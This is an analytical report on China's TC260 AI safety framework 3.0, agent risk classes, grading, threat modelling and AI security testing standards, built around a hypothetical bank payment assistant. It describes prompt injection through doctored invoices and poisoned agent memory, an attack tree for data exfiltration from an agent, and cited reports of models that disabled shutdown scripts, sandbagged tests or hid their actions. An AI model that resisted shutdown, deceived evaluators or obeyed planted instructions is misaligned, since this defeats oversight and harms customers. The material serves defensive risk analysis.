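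Of the 17 inherent entries, only injection attacks and data poisoning consist wholly of attacks. About six more mix attacks with ordinary faults. Under robustness, for example, TC260 includes both difficult operating conditions and malicious interference. The entry on safety mechanisms covers both closed and open models. Outsiders can't easily audit the rules a developer sets for a closed model. Anyone may be able to remove the safeguards from an open model, and its developer can't send a repair to every copy.

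The framework's entry on synthetic data, which AI systems generate for training other AI systems, describes a risk that doesn't require an attacker. If developers mix synthetic data into a training set carelessly, the model can lose information about rare cases and magnify existing errors. A fraud filter, for example, might fail to recognise an unusual scam because the synthetic transactions rarely included it. But TC260 adds that people might also use synthetic data to work out the original records, so the entry covers a possible attack on privacy too.

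TC260 now lists prompt injection, which the early lists omitted, under injection attacks, beside adversarial examples, tampered weights and backdoors. The harm it names there is illegal output from a model whose safeguards have failed, which doesn't cover a payment to the wrong account. For that, the bank has to look under agent planning, where TC260 mentions the hijacking of an agent's goal.

Embodied AI is AI with a body, such as a robot or a vehicle. TC260 puts adversarial examples and false sensor signals in the same entry as sudden changes in light, because each can make a machine misjudge its surroundings. Hallucinations, which produce false sentences in a chatbot, can injure a patient in a surgical robot. In a group of machines, such as warehouse robots, one faulty or hostile unit can disrupt all the others.

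The cybersecurity branch covers the use of AI to attack other people's networks, whereas MIIT's 2021 paragraph covered only the protection of AI systems. TC260 now puts both kinds of risk in one list because the two can overlap. For example, an agent that exceeds its task and breaks into a network is both a failed AI system and an intruder.

Chinese officials drew attention to both sides in September 2026. Wang Lihong of the Cyberspace Administration warned about advanced models that escape test environments and attack real systems, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Chen Yixin, the state security minister, worried that American models, including Anthropic's Mythos, were a danger to China's critical infrastructure. Wang's warning concerns what a model may do without an attacker's instructions. Chen's concern fits better under the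 spread of attack skills and the growing imbalance in defence, although his statement about a rival's technology is also political.

### Why agents have their own class

Agents were not new to the framework in 2026. A law firm's briefing, Mondaq's *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）* (2026), uses version 2.0 as one source for its definition of an agent. What changed in 3.0 is that they received a separate branch with four kinds of risk:

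1. **Identity and permissions.** An attacker steals the agent's credentials or impersonates it, or the operator gives it more access than it needs.
2. **Planning.** The agent misunderstands its task, takes a wrong route to the goal, or pursues a goal that an attacker has substituted.
3. **Tool calls.** A tool may be malicious, return false data or run out of capacity.
4. **Memory.** The agent keeps something it should have deleted, recalls it wrongly, relies on a planted falsehood, or leaks it.

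Wen argues that agents and embodied AI are treated separately because the direction of influence has changed. People used to bring conduct and information from the physical world into computer networks, but now, he says, an agent's actions on a network can affect the physical world. This argument is persuasive for a robot or a delivery vehicle, but less so for the bank, because its ordinary software was moving real money long before agents existed.

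A better reason in the bank's case is that agents change who can prevent the harm. The model's developer may have done everything properly, while the bank gave the assistant access to every account and no way to check a new payee. TC260 asks for separate responsibilities for model developers, service providers and users, which are hard to assign if the list classes every failure as a model failure.

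In a policy of 8 May 2026, the Cyberspace Administration, the state economic planner and MIIT had already divided agent risks into inherent, supply-chain and application-derived risks, according to the law firm's briefing. The policy also named "operational loss of control" as a risk and required developers to get better at finding and stopping improper behaviour, The Standard reports. Version 3.0, four months later, puts supply-chain risks in the inherent class, so a company that classifies its risks under the May policy will have to reclassify some of them to use the September framework.

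Appendix 2 of version 3.0 is a framework for managing agent risks. *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고* (2026), an opinion article on the South Korean news site OhmyNews, describes four of its demands. An operator should give each agent a unique identity, grant it only the permissions it needs, and have a person approve high-risk actions. When the agent retires, the operator should withdraw its credentials and shut down its remaining processes. The article compares this to managing staff from hiring to retirement. The comparison makes the demands easy to remember, but it isn't exact, because an operator can't discipline or sue an agent.

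In the bank's case, a unique identity lets an investigator find out which agent sent a payment. Restricted permissions could stop the assistant from paying more than a fixed sum. Neither would stop the theft in which a false account number is planted in the assistant's memory through a contract, because the right assistant would be making a permitted kind of payment. Human approval could stop it, but only if the approver sees the account number. Someone who sees only "monthly fee, usual supplier" would probably approve the payment.

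The planned mandatory standard for agents could make some of these recommendations binding. According to OhmyNews, the framework feeds into national standards, which feed into rules for each industry, and companies use those rules to grade their own systems.

### How the grading works

Classification records the kind of risk, while grading determines how much an operator should do about it. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) defines tiers as categories of expected harm that determine in advance which safeguards and responses will apply. Setting these in advance matters because if the bank decides what a serious risk requires only after it has found one, it has an incentive to call the risk moderate.

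TC260's three dimensions for grading are the setting in which people use the AI, its level of intelligence and the scale of its use. Appendix 1 contains the grading principles, and OhmyNews describes a five-level scheme with more detailed rules for each industry. The article presents the five levels as new in version 3.0, but version 2.0 already had grading principles, so parts of the scheme may be older.

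Suppose the bank first uses its model to draft replies that an employee checks, later lets it answer customers directly, and finally lets it make payments for ten million people. The grade should rise even though the weights stay the same, because the model now acts with less supervision and affects more people. The grade therefore depends on how the model is used as well as on the model itself, and a supplier who advertises a model as "low-risk" leaves out most of what determines the grade.

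In the second half of his interview, included in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen described the intended result as a moving balance, with stricter measures where the risk is higher and lighter ones where it is lower. The setting and scale indicate a good deal about how bad a failure would be, and the level of intelligence may affect both severity and likelihood. But likelihood is hard to judge because none of the three directly measures how often failures happen or how many criminals are trying to cause them.

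Other Chinese researchers have tried to score individual risks. In *Risk Analysis and Response Strategies of Large Language Models for Security Governance*, 贾, 张 and colleagues (2026) found existing classification and grading schemes fragmented. They used AI and human experts to break down real cases, recorded the risks on standard cards, and graded them high, medium or low with a modified version of DREAD. DREAD is an older method of scoring software threats by damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. It suits a doctored invoice well, but a misread invoice involves no attacker to discover or exploit anything, so at least two of the original five scores need a new meaning.

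### Four entries that test the scheme

**Hallucination** is the easiest entry to classify. TC260 attributes it to fitting a complicated world with limited data and statistical methods that cannot be completely reliable. It belongs in the inherent class because the fault lies in the model and there is no attacker. It is also straightforward to test. If a laboratory checks the assistant's work on 3,000 randomly chosen, ordinary invoices and finds nothing invented, it can be about 95 per cent confident that the true hallucination rate is below one in 1,000, as long as future invoices resemble the sample.

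The classes overlap even here. TC260 mentions hallucination again under embodied AI, as a cause of physical injury. Covering the cause in the first entry and the result in the second makes sense if readers know to consult both.

**Poisoned agent memory** requires an attacker, and it also appears twice. TC260's data poisoning entry now includes tampering with an agent's memory, a document store or a web source after deployment, which fills the gap in its 2019 entry. The second appearance is in the memory entry for agents. The contract that plants a false account number fits both entries, because the first covers how the false information gets in and the second covers the wrong decision that may follow.

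The bank learns almost nothing about this risk from three thousand clean contracts. The laboratory has to attack the memory and keep testing after the document has been read, possibly in a different conversation, because the damage may appear later. The law firm's briefing gives the example of a false refund policy in a memory that several customer-service agents share. Each agent may then issue wrong refunds long after the attacker has left.

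The memory entry also includes failures without an attacker, such as distorted recall. An operator might fix those with better storage and still have an assistant that is just as likely to accept a stranger's note as true, so the entry is too broad to use as the name of a test.

**A model that deceives its evaluators** doesn't fit the pattern of an attack or a defect. It can do so without an outside attacker, and "defect" is an odd word for a model that competently pursues the wrong result. TC260 classifies this as behaviour that departs from expectations, citing industry reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, or that recognised a test and then performed worse on purpose or hid what they had done. Whether such behaviour is deliberate is disputed, but the classification doesn't depend on the answer.

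This entry affects how well the other risks can be measured. The error rate in a hallucination test, for example, estimates the error rate in use. But if a model behaves differently when it detects a test, the two rates can differ by an unknown amount, and a larger sample of the same test won't reveal the gap. Evaluators then need tests that look like real work, records of behaviour after deployment, or a way to examine what is happening inside the model. TC260 acknowledges that such behaviour challenges the validity of safety evaluations, but lists it only as one entry under "model". It could reasonably have treated this as a problem for the whole list.

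**Supply cut off by foreign export controls** is the most unusual risk in the inherent class, because the deliberate actor is a government making policy rather than an intruder tampering with a system. TC260 accuses certain countries of maliciously blocking the supply of chips, software, tools and services through technological monopoly and export controls. OhmyNews calls this the most notable clause in the framework.

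The entry concerns somebody withholding a good part, which is easy to confuse with a supply-chain attack, where somebody slips in a harmful one. TC260 covers backdoors and weaknesses in software parts under the neighbouring entry on components.

Dependence on one supplier is an inherent risk because it is a weakness of the system itself. If the bank can't get replacement chips or security updates, its assistant may stop working or become easier to attack. A foreign policy that exploits this dependence, such as an export ban, would fit better in another class, because TC260 defines inherent risks as technical defects or weaknesses. Testing a model can't measure the probability of a ban, so the bank needs a list of its suppliers, an estimate of how long its stocks would last, and a judgement about foreign governments.

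### Should all this be in one list?

The four cases support a serious objection to the framework: it mixes attacks, defects and geopolitics, although evidence used to assess one is of little use for another. Depending on the "inherent risk" it is assessing, the bank may need a random sample, a hostile test or a reading of trade policy, even though the term suggests a technical finding. A single grade can hide these differences. If two risks both receive a grade of four, a manager may assume that somebody has measured them equally well.

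*A Safety Risk Taxonomy of AI Systems Based on Decidability Theory*, a Chinese journal paper, instead sorts risks into three levels by what people can know about them. At the first level, a procedure can always determine before use whether the system is safe. At the second, a search can find a failure if one exists, but failing to find one never proves that the system is safe. At the third, an unsafe system may go undetected forever.

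A rule that blocks payments above a fixed sum is close to the first level. Whether any document could trick the assistant is closer to the second, because the bank can keep testing documents and may find one that does, but it can't test them all. The paper places current AI below the third level and recommends controls during operation, such as isolation, human intervention and the ability to undo actions. This advice is useful to engineers, but it would not help an official decide what to do about export controls, which are not a property of a program.

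The main reply to the objection is that a regulator may have to act on a fraud, a faulty robot and a shortage of chips, and needs one list to ensure that some department is responsible for each. Taiwan's government has made a similar choice, despite its very different politics. Its Ministry of Digital Affairs wrote *人工智慧風險分類框架* (2026) mainly for ministries that have to make rules for their own sectors. The framework has three classes of risk and 20 subclasses, ranging from security vulnerabilities and false information to disordered competition between states, according to 聯合新聞網's *數發部公告AI風險分類框架* (2026). Ministries first list the uses of AI in their sectors, then identify the risks, assess their severity and choose a response.

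Taiwan's example suggests that the mixture comes largely from the job of governing AI, and not just from China's dispute with the United States. It doesn't prove that TC260 put every entry in the right place, and both lists may draw on the same international literature.

The reply works for a list meant to assign responsibility, but not for a list of tests. 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) reports that Wang Zhiwei, an official at the Cyberspace Administration's data and technical support centre, said regular professional testing is still lacking for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safeguards. MIIT's paragraph covered this kind of problem in 2021, and naming these problems in a broader framework has not led to regular testing for them.

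TC260 could keep its single list and add a column showing whether each harm comes from an attacker, an ordinary fault, the system's own unexpected behaviour, or an outside decision. A laboratory could then select the entries that involve an attacker and leave the rest to other specialists. It would still have to find out what each attacker can do. "An attacker tampers with the agent's memory" could describe an employee who can edit the database or a stranger who can only send a contract, and an assistant that resists the stranger may have no defence against the employee.

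## Threat models: what the attacker wants, knows and can change

In 2021 MIIT asked for threat models without saying what they should contain. A threat model records how attackers differ, so that a laboratory knows which one it is imitating. For example, an employee who can edit an AI assistant's memory has different access from a stranger who can only send it a contract, though both may want a payment to their own account.

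### The parts of a threat model

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, sort the assumptions in a threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. For a bank, a finer division into six parts is more useful:

- The asset is what the bank wants to protect, such as customers' money, their documents or the model's weights.
- The goal is what the attacker wants to do to the asset. It can be specific (a payment to one account) or general (any wrong payment).
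- Knowledge covers what the attacker has seen, from the weights and the defences down to nothing at all.
- Access covers what the attacker can alter or observe. A former employee of the developer may know the weights but be unable to change anything, while a supplier can change an invoice without knowing the weights.
- The budget limits the attempts, the size of each change, the computing power or the money.
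- The condition of success is an event that a tester can check, such as the arrival of one payment.

Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works, a rule called Kerckhoffs' principle. The defender may still keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and nobody can work it out by querying the system. A payment password can meet both conditions, but the bank's standing instructions to the assistant probably can't, because a customer may be able to get the model to repeat them.

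The word "robust" has no testable meaning until somebody specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can change. If the bank calls its assistant robust and a critic fools it, the bank can reply that no real criminal would attack that way, while the critic can always imagine an attacker who rewrites the weights. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) gives an example of a complete claim that one experiment could disprove: 90 per cent accuracy against an attacker who has full white-box access and may change each pixel by up to 0.031, or about 8 of the usual 255 brightness steps.

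*Physical AI* (2026) warns against comparing success rates across threat models, since a backdoor that produces a chosen action and a sticker that makes a robot worse at its task pose different risks. If one supplier reports that 1 per cent of attacks on its assistant succeeded and another reports 5 per cent, the bank can't tell which assistant is safer until it knows what each group of testers could do.

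### Four attacks as formulas

Researchers write the main attacks as optimisation or statistical problems, so they have to state the budget. In the formulas below, *f*(*x*; *w*) is again a model with input *x* and weights *w*, but *y* now stands for the correct answer. The loss *L* is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse.

**Evasion.** The attacker looks for the change δ that does the most damage without exceeding a size ε:

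maximise *L*(*f*(*x* + δ; *w*), *y*) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The bars stand for a chosen measure of size. To score a whole system, a tester finds this maximum for many inputs and takes the average. Ordinary testing averages the loss on unaltered inputs and can easily miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have just under a 0.1 per cent chance of finding a failure, whereas an attacker searches for one deliberately. The exact maximum is usually too hard to compute, so testers use an approximate search, and a poor search makes the system look safer than it is.

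**Poisoning.** The attacker chooses up to *k* training examples *P*, but the damage depends on what the developer's training does with them. This gives one problem inside another:

maximise *L*(*V*; *w*′) over all *P* with at most *k* examples, where *w*′ minimises *L*(*D* ∪ *P*; *w*)

Here *D* is the clean training data, *V* is the set of inputs on which the attacker wants the model to fail, and *w*′ is the set of weights that training produces. For a backdoor, *V* consists of inputs that carry the trigger, and the attacker also requires the model to work on other inputs. In a very simple case, a filter learns only the average payment. If 99 payments of 100 yuan are on record, adding one of 10,100 yuan doubles the average to 200 yuan. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that, with a large language model, checking the effect of a candidate *P* can require a new training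 run, which may cost millions of dollars.

**Extraction.** The attacker sends at most *Q* queries and uses the answers to build a copy *g*:

maximise the share of inputs for which *g*(*x*) = *f*(*x*; *w*), using at most *Q* queries

**Membership inference.** The attacker has a record and tests two hypotheses, that it was in the training data (*H*<sub>1</sub>) or that it wasn't (*H*<sub>0</sub>). He measures something about the model's response, such as its confidence *t*, and decides that the record was in the data if

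*p*(*t* | *H*<sub>1</sub>) / *p*(*t* | *H*<sub>0</sub>) > τ

The ratio shows how much more likely that response would be if the record had been in the data. With a higher threshold τ, the attacker wrongly labels fewer records as members but misses more true members. The attacker can estimate both probabilities by training substitute models on data whose membership is known.

Whether such an attack succeeds depends on what the attacker needs from it. Suppose the employer from the earlier example uses a test to find applicants who are in the bank's file of defaulters, and it detects 60 per cent of those in the file but wrongly accuses 5 per cent of the rest. If 2 per cent of applicants are in the file, only about one accusation in five is correct. The attack might succeed as a statistical experiment and still be a poor way to choose staff. For language models, even the hypotheses being tested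 can be unclear. Rando and colleagues note that a model may know the plot of a novel from reviews without having been trained on the novel itself.

These attacks also require different access. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) collects threat models from research. In these, a poisoner has to alter training data but doesn't need to see the model's outputs. Extraction and membership inference require access to the outputs but no changes to the training data. A defence against one attack may therefore do nothing against another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, gives the example of training a classifier on adversarial examples, which can make it resist small changes to an input without revealing a backdoor in its data.

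### One filter, three answers

A hypothetical fraud filter scores each transfer by adding up three weighted features, all measured on a common scale. The weights are 2 for the amount, 0.5 for the lateness of the hour, and −1 for the age of the receiving account, which is negative because old accounts are less suspicious. The filter blocks any transfer that scores above zero. A thief knows the weights, and his transfer scores 0.7.

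Suppose first that the attacker can change every feature by up to ε. He lowers the amount, uses an older account and sends the money earlier in the day. The score falls by 2ε + 1ε + 0.5ε = 3.5ε, so it reaches zero at ε = 0.7 / 3.5 = 0.2.

If the limit instead applies to the total Euclidean distance (the straight-line distance between the old and new transfers, with the features as coordinates), the thief does best by changing each feature in proportion to its weight. The score then falls by ε√(2² + 1² + 0.5²), or about 2.29ε, and reaches zero when ε is about 0.31.

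A real thief may also be unable to get an older account. If he can change only the amount and the hour, each by up to ε, the score falls by 2.5ε and reaches zero when ε is 0.28.

| What the thief may change | Score reaches zero at | Score with a budget of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the three features by up to ε | 0.20 | −0.175, payment goes through |
| All three, with total distance up to ε | 0.31 | 0.127, blocked |
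| Amount and hour only, each by up to ε | 0.28 | 0.075, blocked |

The filter and the number 0.25 are the same in all three threat models, but the payment goes through under only one of them because 0.25 allows a different amount of change in each. Changing all three features by 0.25 moves the transfer 0.43 from where it started, well beyond the distance limit.

A bank could truthfully claim that this filter withstands any change of total distance up to 0.3. An attack that moves each feature by 0.21 would get the payment through, but its total distance is 0.36, so it wouldn't disprove the claim. Carlini and colleagues insist on this distinction, but add that such an attack is still useful to know about because it may show that the claim has little practical value.

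If the thief doesn't know the weights but the filter returns exact scores, he can recover the weights with four queries, one for a starting transfer and one after changing each feature in turn. If the filter returns only "blocked" or "paid", he needs more queries because he has to find the point where the answer changes.

### From a model to a whole system

The formulas describe only the model, but the bank's assistant also has a memory and payment tools, and it receives documents from strangers. Security engineers usually start a threat model by drawing a data-flow diagram. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026) lists the diagram's four elements: external entities, processes, data stores and the flows between them. In the bank's diagram, the shop owner and the supplier are external entities, the language model and the payment software are processes, and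 the assistant's memory is a data store.

The engineers then mark trust boundaries, the lines where data pass from people or machines the bank doesn't control to those it does. *AI Threats*, a No Starch Press chapter on securing AI systems, gives an example in which the user's side is low-trust, the interface to the model is medium-trust, and the databases and the model behind it are high-trust. These zones suit a conventional application, but an assistant with memory can undermine them, because the false account number from the supplier's contract ends up in the bank's own database, inside the high-trust zone. For an agent, the level of trust has to depend on where each piece of text came from as well as where the bank stores it.

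STRIDE, a widely used checklist, prompts engineers to look for six kinds of threat at each part of the diagram. For the bank, they might be:

- spoofing: a criminal sends an invoice in a real supplier's name;
- tampering: somebody edits a note in the assistant's memory;
- repudiation: an owner denies having asked for a payment, and the bank has no record to settle the dispute;
- information disclosure: the assistant reveals another customer's balance;
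- denial of service: a flood of long documents makes it unusable;
- elevation of privilege: text from a stranger acquires the owner's power to pay.

*STRIDE-AI* (2026) adapts these categories to machine learning. Tampering includes contaminating the training data, and elevation of privilege includes jailbreaking, which means getting a model to bypass its safeguards. But attacks don't always fit neatly into one category. In a single article, the security company Sophos connects prompt injection with spoofing, tampering and information disclosure. This matters little if engineers use the checklist only as a reminder, but two teams that count threats by category could get very different totals.

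Agents cause a bigger problem because they choose some of their own steps. *Securing Agentic AI* (2025) argues that STRIDE captures an agent's reasoning and emergent behaviour poorly, and that PASTA, another established method, assumes fixed data flows and attacker goals. *ASTRIDE* (2025) adds threats specific to agents and uses AI models to analyse the diagrams automatically. This analysis can't cover a flow that is missing from the diagram, so the bank's engineers should draw every tool the assistant can call, including those they don't expect it to use.

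An attack tree shows how individual weaknesses combine. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) starts with a harm and works backwards to the objectives an attacker must achieve, the techniques for each, and the exact places where those techniques could enter the system. For each route, it compares the attacker's skill with the skill the route requires, then estimates the chance of success against the existing controls. Each objective takes the rating of its easiest route, and an attack that needs several objectives takes the rating of the hardest one.

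They tried this on a hypothetical deployment of OpenClaw that a developer uses to run a booking service. A malicious customer emails an attachment with hidden instructions to look up other customers' records and send them out. The attack has two objectives, to redirect the agent and to get the data out. Its initial risk score was 9, or "very high". Running the agent's commands in a container without network access left the score at 9, because the agent could still send data by email or hide it in an image link. Restricting email recipients and removing links from the agent's replies lowered the score to 3, or "moderate". The chance of redirecting the agent stayed high because it still had to read customers' emails.

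The bank can apply the same reasoning. For a thief to receive money, the assistant must request the transfer and the transfer must pass the bank's checks. The thief could trigger the request with a doctored invoice (likely), a note planted in the assistant's memory (less likely) or a backdoor (unlikely), so the rating for this first objective is "high". If the bank checks only the size of the payment, passing the checks is also easy. Asking the owner to confirm each new account would make passing them hard, and the rating for the whole attack would fall even though the model would be just as easy to fool.

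The ratings are expert judgements on coarse scales, not measured frequencies, and the rule for combining them is crude because it counts only the easiest route. If three independent routes each had a 30 per cent chance of success, an attacker who tried all three would succeed about 66 per cent of the time, but the rule would give 30 per cent. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that their rule may underestimate risk when several moderate routes interact, and recommend also looking at all the routes together.

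### The bank assistant, stage by stage

A full threat model for the assistant needs at least one attacker for each stage of its life cycle. The attackers and figures below are invented, but a bank would have to make similar choices.

| Stage | Asset | Attacker and goal | Knowledge and access | Budget | The attack succeeds if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Payment rules | A contractor wants a gap to exploit later | Reads and edits the specification | One change that survives review | The finished assistant can pay a new account without confirmation |
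| Data collection | Training data | A fraudster wants the model to trust a certain phrase | Publishes documents that the developer collects; never sees the weights | 500 documents in a million | The phrase makes the finished assistant more likely to pay |
| Training | Weights | A worker at the firm that rents out the computers wants a backdoor | Sees and changes data and weights | One training run | The trigger works and ordinary accuracy falls by less than one point |
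| Testing | Test results | A supplier wants to sell a weak model | Knows the test invoices in advance | The whole test set | The model passes, then fails on new invoices of the same kind |
| Deployment | Instructions and credentials | An intruder wants control of payments | Has an engineer's stolen password | One hour before discovery | He changes an instruction or copies a credential |
| Use | Customers' money | A supplier wants a payment to his own account | Black-box access; writes any text in his documents | 100 documents | One payment arrives within 60 days |
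| Updating | Bank's software | A criminal wants to run his own program | Controls one outside software library | One release | The altered library runs on the bank's machines |
| Retirement | Stored documents | A buyer of old equipment wants personal data | Holds a discarded disk | No time limit | He recovers one customer's document |

In the table, the supplier has 60 days, which is long enough for the planted contract to produce a payment that a shorter test would miss. He can also use "any text", so a laboratory that tried only visible instructions would be testing a weaker attacker than the one in the table.

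A threat model should also list what it leaves out. This one excludes thieves who steal the owner's unlocked phone and bank employees who approve false payments, because the bank has other controls for them. It also treats each attacker separately, although one person might appear in several rows. The fraudster who plants a phrase during data collection could later use it in an invoice as a supplier, and neither row alone describes that attack.

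### Do the models describe real attackers?

A precise threat model can still be unrealistic. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) found that well over fifty papers on defences used much the same rules, in which the attacker receives a randomly chosen input and may change it only slightly. They could not find a convincing example of a real product whose attackers would need to make changes that nobody could notice.

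Real attackers often have more freedom. A pirate who streams a boxing match can crop the picture to avoid detection, because his viewers will put up with it. A spammer can draw an image from scratch, so it doesn't have to resemble an original. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. The usual measures of distance also correspond poorly to what people notice. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel hardly changes how it looks, but can produce a large measured distance.

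Gilmer and colleagues suggest asking instead what the attacker has to preserve. Sometimes the altered input must keep its content, sometimes it only has to look unsuspicious, and sometimes there is no restriction. This question works well for the bank. If the shop owner reads an invoice before uploading it, the supplier has to make it look genuine to her. If the bank's software collects invoices automatically, the supplier can write anything in them.

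Carlini and colleagues, who include Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of that paper, accept that small-change models are very limited. They defend these models as a minimum test, because a system that can't withstand small changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers. This is a good argument if the real attacker can do everything the modelled one can, and more, but it is weaker if he can't. The fraud filter fails at a budget of 0.2 if the thief can alter every feature, but withstands a budget of 0.25 if he can't get an older account. A bank that looked only at the first result might spend money on a weakness that this thief can't exploit.

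Evidence from practice partly supports the critics. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) reports that attackers mostly use simple tactics instead of the calculations in research papers. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar argument about network intrusion detection software, because outsiders can't see the model's weights and the software isn't built to answer their queries. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* finds that published attacks with reported success rates above 95 per cent using fewer than 1,000 queries are less effective against real cloud services.

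Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. All six attacks they asked about were possible in practice, but researchers tended to assume that attackers could alter too much training data and send too many queries. The survey is useful, but its participants were volunteers, recruited partly through social media and personal contacts. It also excluded people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, so it provides little evidence about assistants like the bank's.

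Criminals also sometimes choose expensive attacks, so a sensible attacker budget in a threat model depends on what the attacker could gain. No Starch Press describes a fake hotel that a criminal network set up to break into guests' computers over the Wi-Fi. Almost a year after a mining company's chief executive stayed there, the criminals used his email account to order transfers worth millions of dollars. The hotel probably cost hundreds of thousands, a reasonable investment given the return.

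Language models have changed the dispute, because prompt injection is both practical and simple. The attacker only has to write a sentence, which makes it the kind of tactic that Apruzzese and colleagues describe. But it is much harder to define mathematically. Rando and colleagues explain that limiting attackers to small changes made sense for image classifiers, because an attacker who turns a picture of a cat into one of a dog hasn't fooled the classifier. Jailbreaks have no such natural limit, because a harmful answer is unacceptable whatever the question was. Success is also often hard to define, since people can disagree about whether an answer is harmful.

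Researchers are finally working on the real problem instead of a toy version, a point Rando and colleagues discuss, but this doesn't make progress easier to measure. They recommend narrower, well-defined problems for scientific understanding, but accept that demonstrating a vague but serious danger can still be valuable. *A Realistic Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* proposes a compromise that limits how far the attacker's text may depart from natural language and how much computing the attacker may use. These limits make attacks easier to compare, though the supplier's plain sentence, "pay this account instead", would easily satisfy both.

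Analysts can turn only some of the listed threats into precise threat models. They can do this fairly well for theft from the bank, because the payment records show whether an attack succeeded and the bank can count the documents a supplier sends. For a threat such as "the assistant gives harmful financial advice", what counts as a successful attack is a matter of judgement, so two competent analysts could write different models.

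### When the harm starts in the system itself

All of this assumes a person who chooses to attack. Van hamme and colleagues also consider a case in their OpenClaw study where a developer makes a routine request and the agent causes harm by mistake. The agent writes a database command but leaves out the condition that limits it to certain records, so it corrupts customers' bookings and triggers mistaken refunds. For such cases, they replace the attacker's skill with the probability that the fault occurs and keep the rest of the attack tree. The model still includes the asset, the agent's access and the harmful event, but it no longer includes an attacker's goal or knowledge, so it is strictly a risk model rather than a threat model.

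A single probability works less well for a model that recognises tests and behaves differently in them, one of the inherent risks in TC260's framework. The bank can instead put the assistant in the attacker's place. Its access is the set of tools and permissions that the bank has given it. Its knowledge includes the bank's instructions, customers' documents and whatever it can find out about the checks. Its goal is unknown, so the bank has to define success by the harm alone, for example any payment that no customer requested. The calculation becomes

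maximise harm(*a*) over all *a* in *A*

where *A* is the set of everything the assistant's permissions allow it to do. Nobody has to settle whether the system "wants" anything, because the result depends only on what it can do.

The budget changes most, because a supplier has a hundred documents while the assistant handles every customer's requests. If the bank allows payments of 5,000 yuan a day per customer and has ten million customers, the theoretical maximum is 50 billion yuan a day. The limit per customer may be adequate against suppliers but almost useless against a fault or hidden behaviour that affects every copy of the model at once, so the bank would also need a limit for the whole service.

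If the bank applies this approach so widely that the assistant can do no harm, the assistant will be able to do very little work. The approach also depends on ordinary software to enforce the permissions. If the assistant can edit its own permissions, or persuade an employee to extend them, *A* is larger than the bank thought and the calculated maximum is too low.

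## Standards for testing the security of AI systems

Besides a threat model describing the attacker, a laboratory also needs a testing standard that sets how many times to attack, what counts as a success, and how many successes are too many, so that different laboratories get similar results for the same system. China has issued several AI security standards since MIIT's draft plan, and one of them sets precise sample sizes and pass marks. However, these apply mainly to the text a model generates. Under the same standard, assessors judge resistance to attack mostly from the company's own records.

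### What two laboratories have to agree on

Suppose two laboratories attack the bank's assistant with doctored invoices. One reports that 0.2 per cent of the attacks succeeded, the other 8 per cent. Neither has necessarily made a mistake. To prevent such results, a standard has to fix seven things:

- The object under test. One laboratory may have attacked the language model alone, and the other the whole assistant, including the software that checks payments.
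- The threat model. An instruction hidden in white text is a different attack from a visible one.
- The test set. One laboratory may simply have written better invoices.
- The procedure. A language model can answer the same input differently each time, so the result depends on how often the testers repeat each invoice and whether they clear the assistant's memory in between.
- The metric. Testers can count successful invoices, or attackers who succeed at least once in a hundred tries.
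- The pass mark. Without one, two laboratories with the same figure can reach opposite verdicts.
- Retesting. A result from March says little about a model that the bank installs in June.

The test set is the hardest of these to standardise. If the standards body publishes the test invoices, any laboratory can repeat the test, but a supplier can also train its model on them. If each laboratory writes its own, the supplier can't prepare as easily, but the results are harder to compare. One compromise is to publish the rules for writing the invoices, but keep the invoices secret and replace them regularly.

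### How far Chinese standards bind

The letters before a Chinese standard's number show its legal force. GB marks a mandatory national standard, such as GB 45438-2025 on labelling AI-generated content, which took effect on 1 September 2025. GB/T marks a recommended standard, and GB/Z a guidance document. Ministries also issue industry standards for their own sectors, and associations issue standards that are normally voluntary. TC260's secretariat publishes a separate series of advisory practice guides.

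Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required a security assessment from providers of generative AI services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. TC260 published a technical document in February 2024 to support these assessments, and it later became a recommended (GB/T) standard. Jia Kai of Shanghai Jiao Tong University noted in *厘清算法安全（影响）评估制度逻辑* that the document was not binding and that its effect would depend on how regulators, developers and outside assessors used it. Even so, a company that needs a regulator's approval has good reason to follow the method the regulator is likely to use.

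In their 2024 guidelines, MIIT and its partners set a target of more than 50 new national and industry standards for AI by 2026. The target is only for the number of standards, so China could meet it without having any tests that two laboratories could repeat.

### The 2023 standard for machine-learning algorithms

TC260 was already working on a test standard when MIIT asked for one. It completed a draft for comment, *Information security technology-Security specification and assessment methods for machine learning algorithms* (2021), on 27 July, fifteen days after MIIT posted the plan. The drafters included CAICT, Huawei and Tencent, which had all already written about attacks on AI.

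The final version appears to be GB/T 42888-2023, the Standardization Administration of China's *Information security technology—Assessment specification for security of machine learning algorithms* (2023), which came out two years later. It took effect on 1 March 2024 and was still valid in December 2025. It covers algorithms from design to retirement and has separate requirements and assessment methods for the technology and for services that use it. An assessor prepares, writes a test scheme, carries it out, judges the results and reports them. Two annexes deal with recommendation services, such as those that rank news or videos. The standard is therefore broader than MIIT's request, which was about attacks.

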